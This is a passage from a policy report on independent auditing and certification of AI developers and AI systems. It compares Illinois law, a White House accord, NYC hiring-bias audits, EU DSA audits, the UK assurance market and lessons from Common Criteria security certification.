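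The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and customers could still mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring her business. Her objection is still sound, and much of it also applies to Illinois law, which bans financial interests but does not require accreditation.

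Anthropic's response to the accord shows how much the companies can decide for themselves. In its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the pledge covers "auditors or evaluators", two groups with different skills. An auditor with an accounting background may know how to test whether staff follow a procedure, while an evaluator of AI models may know how to test whether a model can help an attacker. Anthropic has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

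Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand frontier models and how tests of them can go wrong. They should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. This goes beyond the Illinois ban on financial interests. Giving evaluators access like an employee's could also reveal much more than documents alone. But Anthropic set these conditions itself and can change them, and another signatory can choose weaker ones without breaking the accord.

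### The government's own access to models

The federal government also examines some models itself before release. In June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for these reviews. Under the framework, developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Participation is voluntary, and the framework covers the models most capable of cyberattacks. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

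Leading AI companies agreed to the framework at the White House in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public cannot see which models it covers or where the thresholds lie. Government experts have some advantages over a hired auditor, since they may know about secret threats and the developer neither chooses nor pays them. But a customer gains little from a check whose criteria are secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether it counts as a conformity assessment.

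The government has stronger powers outside the framework. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. A developer that ignores a federal request may therefore risk far more than the $1 million penalty for skipping an audit in Illinois.

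| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | Government access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each year, once a developer passes the thresholds for computing power and revenue | A company's signature | A planned release of a model that the unpublished framework covers |
| Assessor | A third party that the developer chooses | An external auditor or evaluator that the developer chooses | The federal government |
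| Criterion | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Whether the company's internal controls work | Unpublished |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of receipt | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | The government keeps the framework private |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None announced | None in the framework, but the government has used export controls |

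### How state and federal audits could fit together

An audit under the accord will not replace the one required in Illinois. Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state has designated it as equivalent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, which the accord does not do because it is voluntary. The Great American AI Act might meet this condition, since it would require more frequent audits and licensed auditors. But its audits would have to cover the reporting of serious incidents, which the Illinois audits do not.

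The accord could still help its signatories prepare for audits under the Illinois Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, and the signatories will have had an auditor for a year by January 2028. They may never need the mandatory audit, though, because the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, and Congress could override the Act before the first audit begins.

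## Has an industry of AI assessors formed so far?

Thousands of people already work in AI assurance, the business of measuring AI systems and telling others how far to trust them, but few do independent audits. New York City and the EU have required outside audits of algorithms since 2023. In New York, small specialist firms run a narrow test for bias in hiring software. In the EU, three large accounting firms took most of the contracts to audit online platforms. Britain has more than 500 AI assurance companies but no general legal duty to audit AI, so legal duties cannot be the only source of demand.

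### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer in the city that relies heavily on Sifter's scores must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for bias. The auditor compares how the software treats people by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

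If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio is the women's selection rate, 0.45, divided by the men's, 0.5, or 0.9. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search for these documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

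The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same version of Sifter's software and only one would need an audit. An applicant cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score, so a missing report might mean that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

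Several auditors said that some employers also bought audits and kept them private. A low ratio on an employer's own website could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. The number of published reports is therefore a lower bound on the work auditors did. Selective publication may also explain why only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, even though auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that level.

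### What the New York auditors produced

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. The auditors averaged four published reports each in 16 months, which is probably too few to sustain a firm that sells nothing else. Repeat business was also unreliable, since only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up report in 2024.

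In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier finding of nine in 386, because one audit contains many ratios. The true share could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose Sifter's auditor leaves out 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 45 out of 120, or 0.375, and the impact ratio from 0.9 to 0.75. If the software selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

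Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, but this assumes the worst case for each group in turn, which is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

Other faults came from the auditors' own choices. The law lets them use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some used scores from a random number generator, which contain no information about how the software treats anyone. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published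 audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

Because the law prescribes a calculation, software can do much of the assessment. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool they built at the audit firm Eticas.ai to streamline compliance. Such a narrow requirement can create a market for cheap reports without producing many assessors who can find other faults in a product like Sifter's.

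Weak enforcement gave employers little reason to buy even those reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking for demonstrations of the tools. Until it acts on them, New York remains a poor test of how large a market an enforced audit requirement would create.

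### Who won the European contracts

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit covers all their duties under the Act, including those on recommendation algorithms, targeted advertising and the protection of children. Auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that this audit requirement and similar powers in Britain's Online Safety Act lay the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry.

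The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in late 2024, covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that EY alone audited five of the eight social media platforms. Many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*.

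The other two contracts went to FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI was also one of the two busiest auditors in New York, so at least one specialist has won work under both laws. But a platform audit covers far more than algorithms, and the accounting firms already had the staff and methods to check a large company against a long list of duties. In the second round, 17 of the original 19 services kept their auditor.

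### What the European auditors concluded

In the first year, the auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions on 18 of the 19 services, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among the 23 services in the second year. Only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before, but a service with many obligations can fail overall on a few of them. Platforms did worst on the duty to tell users promptly about decisions on reported content and explain how to challenge them, with negative opinions in 43% of the reports.

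KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement. Its figures also depend on how each auditor worked. For example, Wikipedia had the same auditor in both years but went from no negative opinions in the first to the highest share of any platform in the second. The auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article. KPMG also found that auditors were inconsistent in disclosing how they tested each obligation.

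Critics object mainly to what the auditors examined. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Albert found that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for doing this. Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a launch needs an assessment, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one.

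*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, under which they read records, interview staff, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. These methods suit an accounting control that works the same way every day, but are less suited to a recommendation algorithm, which responds differently to each user.

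Documents can also be wrong about what an algorithm does. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on these explanations would have confirmed something false. Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users and recording what the platform shows them. To check compliance with the ban on targeting children with advertising based on their profiles, an auditor could run accounts for imaginary teenagers with different interests and compare the advertisements they see. This work needs programmers more than accountants, so requiring it would probably change who wins audit contracts.

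Auditors have also declined to give opinions on some of the most disputed questions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that they should often withhold an opinion on duties the European Commission was already investigating. The group reasoned that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on some of the systemic risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for this reason. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

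FTI did not follow that advice. It gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks, partly because X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm and advertising contributed to them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

FTI still audits other platforms. In 2026 it rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site, and Pornhub received a non-compliant rating on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

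The Act now also creates audit work at an AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The audits will cover ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI will need an auditor for this as well as the one it promised the White House, though it could try to hire one firm for both.

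### Britain's billion-pound market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's AI assurance market has 524 companies and employs 12,500 people. The market's gross value added was about £1.01 billion in 2024. The companies' revenue was higher, because gross value added excludes the cost of goods and services they bought from others. The government expects gross value added to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

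These numbers greatly overstate the supply of independent auditors. Only 161 of the firms are based in the UK, and third-party assessors make up a relatively small part of the market. "Assurance" also covers much more than audits. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) includes impact assessments, attempts to provoke harmful outputs, and software that compiles compliance reports. It also calls an assessor a third party only if the assessor has no contract with the company it assesses. By that definition, the auditors that employers hired in New York and platforms hired in the EU would not be third parties.

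The quality of what these companies sell is uncertain. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assessors can earn skills certificates, but no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation body issues them. Assessors report that they struggle to hire people with the right mix of skills and to get information from clients, who worry about trade secrets and security.

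Accounting firms compete for audit work with testing and certification firms that have expanded into AI from other products. The British Standards Institution, for example, tests algorithms, models and datasets, partly against an international standard on measuring bias. Firms that certify management systems now offer certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under that standard, well before any American law required audits of frontier developers. Nonprofits that evaluate frontier models, such as METR and SecureBio, are far smaller than the accounting firms.

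### Who pays when no law requires it

Customers are the most obvious source of voluntary demand. An employer that fears a discrimination claim can refuse to buy Sifter's software without an outside test. Within a month of Local Law 144 taking effect, Wright and colleagues had found audits from five software vendors. The law applies only to employers and employment agencies, but the vendors' customers had a legal duty under it, so this demand was only partly voluntary.

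Public bodies can have the same effect when they buy software. If a city made certification a condition of its contracts, Sifter would have to get certified or lose the city's business, even if no law applied to its other sales. Groves and colleagues recommend encouraging buyers to rely on assurance in this way. An investor could also ask for an audit before putting money into Sifter, but only once per investment rather than every year.

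Insurers could become another source of demand for audits. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions give companies a reason to buy an audit only if another insurer offers the missing cover on better terms to those that pass one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover to audits against a standard called AIUC-1. If such an insurer charged Sifter $80,000 a year without an audit and $50,000 with one, a $20,000 annual audit would save Sifter a net $10,000 a year. This kind of insurance is too new to explain much of the existing industry.

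Voluntary demand from businesses accounts for most of the industry's jobs and money so far. Britain has no general audit duty, but its market employs 12,500 people, while New York's published reports came from 11 auditors and the EU's second round of audits covered 23 services. Some of the British market's clients are probably preparing for the EU AI Act, so expected regulation may account for part of this demand. The professionals whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said both regulation and market forces were likely to drive the field.

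Legal duties probably explain most of the independent audits that the public can read. A company that buys assurance voluntarily can keep the results private, choose a narrow scope, or buy software instead of an audit. New York's law required a statistical test, which attracted small specialists, while the EU's required a check on a company's whole compliance, which attracted accounting firms.

### Are there enough auditors for frontier developers?

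The number of auditors needed is roughly the number of developers, times the audits each one has per year, times the person-months per audit, divided by the months an auditor can work in a year. If six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, each had one audit a year, and each audit took ten people three months (30 person-months), the audits would take 180 person-months a year. If each auditor spent ten months a year on audits, 18 full-time auditors would be enough.

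But the audits may not be spread evenly over the year. The signatories must all hire auditors by the same date, and the Illinois duty starts for every covered developer on 1 January 2028. If all six audits ran in the same three months, they would need 60 people at once. The table compares this case with two more demanding ones, and all the inputs are assumptions.

| Scenario | Developers | Audits a year | Person-months per audit | Full-time auditors needed | People needed if all audits run in the same three months |
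|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits | 6 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 60 |
| Audits twice a year, as in the Great American AI Act | 6 | 2 | 30 | 36 | 60 |
| More developers and deeper audits | 10 | 2 | 90 | 180 | 300 |

Sixty people are less than 0.5% of Britain's assurance workforce, so there are enough people to read policies and interview staff, but too few who can judge whether a developer's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. If half of each team needs that skill and the specialist evaluators can spare 50 people in total, they could supply the 30 specialists needed at the peak of the first two scenarios, but only a third of the 150 needed in the last one.

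Developers could stagger the audits to reduce the peak in demand, as the Illinois law allows. Conflicts of interest would reduce the supply of auditors. For example, an evaluator that helped a developer design its tests should not then audit those tests.

The estimated number of auditors needed depends more on the depth of an audit than on any other assumption. If auditors only reviewed documents and needed ten person-months for each developer, six people could do all the yearly audits. A shortage of specialists may therefore lead to shallower audits rather than leave developers waiting for audits, and the Illinois law does little to prevent this.

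### Should auditors need a licence?

A licence would help customers who cannot judge an auditor's work. An employer in New York may not notice that its auditor used random scores, and Local Law 144 puts duties on the employer but not on the auditor. A licensing body could require auditors to show that they understand such errors, and could suspend those who keep making them. It could not prevent all misconduct, but it could punish firms for it. Albert reports that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in work unrelated to X.

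The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it considered the market too immature for the other two. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills, then work towards certification or registration, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government has also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. It did not propose immediate licensing, and warned that setting up a regulated professional body now might be premature.

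The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify it. Some also worried that standards would limit what auditors look for. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, since auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing a social media platform.

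The cost of a licence falls most heavily on small firms. If a licence costs £60,000 a year in fees, training and paperwork, that is 10% of revenue for a specialist firm earning £600,000, but 0.1% for an accounting firm's AI practice earning £60 million. The time it takes to get a licence also matters. The UK government points to an established certification scheme for security products that takes six months to a year on average and that many firms avoid because of the cost.

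Higher costs could drive out some of the auditors the market most needs. The specialists who can test frontier models mostly work for small organisations, and the one firm that gave negative opinions on systemic risk in the EU's first round was not a large accounting firm. A licence that required an accounting qualification or a long audit record would favour the dominant firms. Licensing individuals by speciality would cost new firms less, because a small evaluator could register its model testers and hire a registered compliance auditor for the rest.

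## What does the certification of security products show?

Since the late 1990s, governments have licensed laboratories to evaluate the security of computer products under an international standard called the Common Criteria. This is the closest precedent for certifying AI systems before sale. Evaluators found flaws and vendors fixed them, but the certificates often covered less than buyers assumed. By 2006, the American scheme had not measured how much it improved security.

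### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Suppose a company called Gatehouse wants to sell a firewall to the US government. It first writes a security target, which describes the firewall's security functions, the environment it will work in and the level of evaluation Gatehouse wants. A group of buyers can write a protection profile, which sets requirements for a type of product. Gatehouse may claim in its security target that the firewall conforms to a profile, but the standard itself does not require it to use one.

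Gatehouse then chooses a commercial laboratory, negotiates a price and pays it. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the American process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology accredits the laboratories. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs, reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate. NIAP publishes a summary, but the laboratory's full report stays private.

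Other countries have their own certifiers. By February 2006, 22 countries recognised one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), although only nine issued any. Gatehouse could therefore sell its firewall in all 22 after one evaluation. The table combines GAO's description of the levels with a count of 186 certified products from Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

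| Level | What the evaluation involves | Certified products |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification, and a check of the user guidance | 5 |
| EAL2 | Examination of the product's structure, for low to moderate assurance | 90 |
| EAL3 | Confirmation of some of the vendor's own tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities | 33 |
| EAL4 | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | 53 |
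| EAL5 | A semiformal design, and a search for weaknesses that a moderately capable attacker could use | 3 |
| EAL6 | A verified semiformal design, and a search for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could use | 0 |
| EAL7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's tests | 2 |

A product's certification level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, regardless of how much the vendor claimed. A firewall whose vendor claims very little can therefore hold a higher level than one whose vendor claims a lot.

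### How government buying paid for the laboratories

From 1 July 2002, US agencies that bought commercial security products for national security systems had to choose evaluated ones, with some exceptions. NIAP's list of evaluated products had about 20 entries in January 2002. By February 2006 it had 127, and ten accredited laboratories were evaluating 142 more products.

In the samples GAO obtained from laboratories, evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 cost at most $350,000 and took at most 25 months. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) reports a typical cost of $250,000 over two years. An official quoted in Shostack's *Common Criteria* gave a wider range, from $100,000 and four months at EAL2 to $750,000 and two years at EAL4. Vendors also needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin.

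About six products entered evaluation each month, or 72 a year. At $250,000 each, the market was worth roughly $18 million a year, an average of $1.8 million for each of the ten laboratories. The laboratories probably earned less than this, because some of the $250,000 may have gone on the vendor's own paperwork. Still, a purchasing rule for one narrow class of government systems was enough to support a small industry, and a similar rule for AI could support one too.

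The government's reviewers became a bottleneck. NIAP lost about ten of them in the 2005 fiscal year, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the list did not have the most current versions.

Evaluation still takes a long time. BAUER GROUP's *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)*, a company guide, estimates a total of 12 to 24 months for EAL4 under the EU's new scheme. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months* is a laboratory's marketing, and its much shorter figure may exclude preparation and the certifier's review.

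### What the certificates left out

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. NIAP's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) lists Science Applications International Corporation as the laboratory that evaluated it. The protection profile used in the evaluation was suitable for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community", according to METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*. It covered accidental or casual attempts to breach the system's security. The certificate therefore gave a company little reason to believe that Windows 2000 would withstand a determined attacker.

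This could happen without any mistake by the laboratory, which checked the product against the profile it was given. Jarvis (2004) objects in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that people misunderstand and often overstate what an EAL shows about security. That is a fair defence of the laboratory, but a certificate is less useful if buyers have to read a technical profile to learn that the certificate assumes friendly users.

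A vendor can also narrow the scope during the evaluation. GAO found that if a laboratory discovered a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Gatehouse could drop its firewall's faulty remote login from the evaluation, obtain the certificate, and still sell the firewall with that login.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes how certification with a narrow scope can leave parts of a product unexamined. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys, reached the highest level of FIPS 140, a related American standard. Evaluators examined its defences against physical tampering, but not the software that was supposed to stop any single person from extracting a bank's most sensitive keys.

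Those keys were 112 bits long, made up of two 56-bit halves. An attacker could have the device generate two separate 56-bit keys and find each by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. This requires at most 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 attempts, compared with up to 2^112 for a whole 112-bit key. The attacker then joined the two keys into a 112-bit key, which the device accepted as strong and used to encrypt the bank's other keys for export. The attack did not require breaking the tamper-proofing for which the device had been certified.

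### Payment terminals that no government had certified

Murdoch and colleagues also studied the terminals on which shoppers type their PINs. The Common Criteria profile for these terminals requires them to resist the addition of any device that records PINs. On one model, the Ingenico i3300, a criminal could intercept unencrypted PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto the line that carried them. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recording device.

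The i3300 terminal was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' representative body, ran the scheme and called such terminals "evaluated" instead of "certified". The researchers asked for the evaluation report but did not get it, and they could not find out which laboratory had done the work.

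This case is weak evidence against full certification, because the scheme did not include the government's review. It is better evidence that a respected standard needs someone to police the use of its name. Murdoch and colleagues had the impression that GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the Common Criteria, had no interest in doing so.

Certification could harm customers who had no part in choosing it. In disputes over fraudulent payments, banks cited it as evidence that the customer must have been careless or dishonest, but they often withheld the evaluation reports. The customer's expert then could not look for gaps in the evaluation. A rejected applicant who challenged a certified version of Sifter's software could face the same difficulty.

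### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

The security chips in passports, bank cards and login devices go through the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found a flaw in the cryptographic library used on chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations.

To sign a message, the chip picks a single-use secret number and calculates its inverse. The time this calculation took depended on the number. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe for a few minutes, recovered the number and worked out the permanent signing key from it. With that key, an attacker can clone a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites.

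The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and skill, and Roche says using an affected YubiKey is still safer than not using one. *EUCLEAK*, from heise online, reports that some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency had the flaw and had to be recertified with updated software.

Passing 80 evaluations may be weak evidence of security if the evaluators all overlook the same attack. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.95^80, or less than 2%. More likely, the evaluations were not independent, or each had almost no chance of finding it. Roche believes nobody had previously shown this type of calculation to be open to such an attack, so the evaluators may all have lacked a reason to look for it. AI auditors who all run the same tests could likewise pass a model many times and learn little more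 than the first audit showed.

### The case for certification

Certification also improved products. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products, which could also benefit their unevaluated products. The official quoted by Shostack claimed that about 40% of evaluated products had gained new or better security features.

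Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that evaluators were "testing the paperwork", not the product. This was an exaggeration, since even EAL1 includes independent tests. He also objected that a vendor might have improved security more by spending the evaluation fee on the product itself, which is harder to answer. Jackson quotes a defender of evaluation who believed it produced more secure products but doubted that vendors were getting the most for their money.

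Nobody could settle the argument, because NIAP had not collected data on the flaws found and fixed during evaluations. Officials blamed confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories. GAO suggested publishing totals that would not identify anyone, and the Defense Department agreed to gather better figures. An AI certification scheme could avoid this problem by requiring laboratories, from the start, to report such totals as a condition of their licences.

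NIAP later stopped accepting targets that vendors had written freely. It now requires each product to conform to a protection profile for its type, with detailed tests attached. Gatehouse can no longer leave out a function that the firewall profile covers, and two laboratories are more likely to run the same tests. A narrower profile does not help against an attack that its writers did not anticipate, such as the one on Infineon's chips.

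### Europe's new certificates

The EU based its own certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, certifiers have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how hard the laboratory tries to find vulnerabilities. Laboratories and certifiers need accreditation for both levels, and for "high" they also need authorisation from a national authority.

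EUCC addresses some of the older problems. It requires monitoring of certified products and sets procedures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities while the certificate is valid. ENISA reports that an amendment of December 2025 changed the rules on certifying a series of products and on keeping a certificate valid as a product changes.

Applicants may still define their own security target unless their product falls under a profile that the regulation makes compulsory. Other vendors could therefore obtain a certificate that assumes the main threat is absent, as happened with Windows 2000. Outside the EU, countries in the international arrangement still accept certificates from the EU's participating public certifiers, but a private certifier's certificates need extra oversight by a national authority to be recognized.

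### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

EUCC certificates are mostly voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make some form of assessment compulsory for most products with software or a network connection. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of ordinary products will assess themselves. Makers of more sensitive products, such as password managers and routers, may do so only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. Firewalls will need an outside assessment in any case. For the most critical products, such as smart cards, the Commission can make a European cybersecurity certificate compulsory.

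If Sifter's customers install its software on their own computers, the software would probably count as an ordinary product. Sifter could then assess its own cybersecurity under this Act, as well as its own compliance with the AI Act under Article 43.

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Those requirements include protection against people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model. A certificate that covers only Sifter's logins and encryption would not create a presumption that Sifter is protected against either kind of attack.

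The presumption also covers only cybersecurity. It provides no evidence that Sifter's scores are accurate or that the software treats women fairly. Moodlight, which sells emotion recognition software, could get the cameras and software certified as secure and would still need a notified body for the rest of the assessment.

### Labels for consumers

Most people will never read a security target, so some governments have tried labels. Singapore's scheme rates connected devices on four levels so that shoppers can compare them. The lower two levels rely on the manufacturer's declaration, and the upper two add laboratory tests.

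The American equivalent, the US Cyber Trust Mark, has struggled. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the voluntary label for devices such as home cameras in 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the Commission began investigating the company's links to China.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

AI developers could manipulate the scope of a certification as easily as firewall vendors can. Sifter could write a target that assumes no applicant hides text in a CV to raise the score, much as the Windows 2000 profile assumed friendly users. A profile written jointly by employers and applicants' groups would leave Sifter less freedom to choose such assumptions.

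Updates would make AI systems harder to keep certified than older products were. The Windows 2000 certificate covered one version with a particular service pack and one patch, so a customer who installed the next security patch no longer had the certified product. NIAP let vendors submit only the changes for review, and GAO noted that evaluation could cost less if a few modules performed all the security functions. But retraining Sifter's model can change all its parameters at once, and no separate module makes the scores fair, so the laboratory would have to repeat its tests on the whole system.

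Certification also needs a statement of what the product should do. The profile for payment terminals required them to resist PIN recorders, so everyone could agree that a terminal defeated with a paperclip had failed. No comparable specification defines the correct score for a job application, and two employers can reasonably disagree about whether five years' experience matters more than a degree. A general-purpose model also has to respond to requests that nobody listed in advance.

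The precedent is more useful where someone can write a narrow requirement. A profile could include the test with paired CVs that differ only in name, or require that an outsider cannot copy a developer's stored model. Even then, the certificate would provide little evidence about how a customer uses the product. Murdoch and colleagues cite a 1970 US government report, by a task force under Willis Ware, that recommended separately certifying each installation and the procedures around it. Common Criteria certification covers only the design, and buyers who want evidence about daily operations have turned to assessments of whole companies, such as SOC 2 reports.

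## What does the certification of companies' cybersecurity show?

Schemes that examine how a company protects its data are a closer precedent for auditing AI developers than the Common Criteria, which are used to certify products. They show that an assessor industry appears when a powerful buyer requires a report. There is much less evidence that the reports improve security. The most ambitious scheme, the US defence department's CMMC, was about to make outside assessment a condition of many contracts when the department suspended that step in July 2026.

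| Scheme | Who demands it | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Business customers | Accounting firms |
| PCI DSS | Payment card networks | Assessors approved by the card industry, or the merchant itself if it is small |
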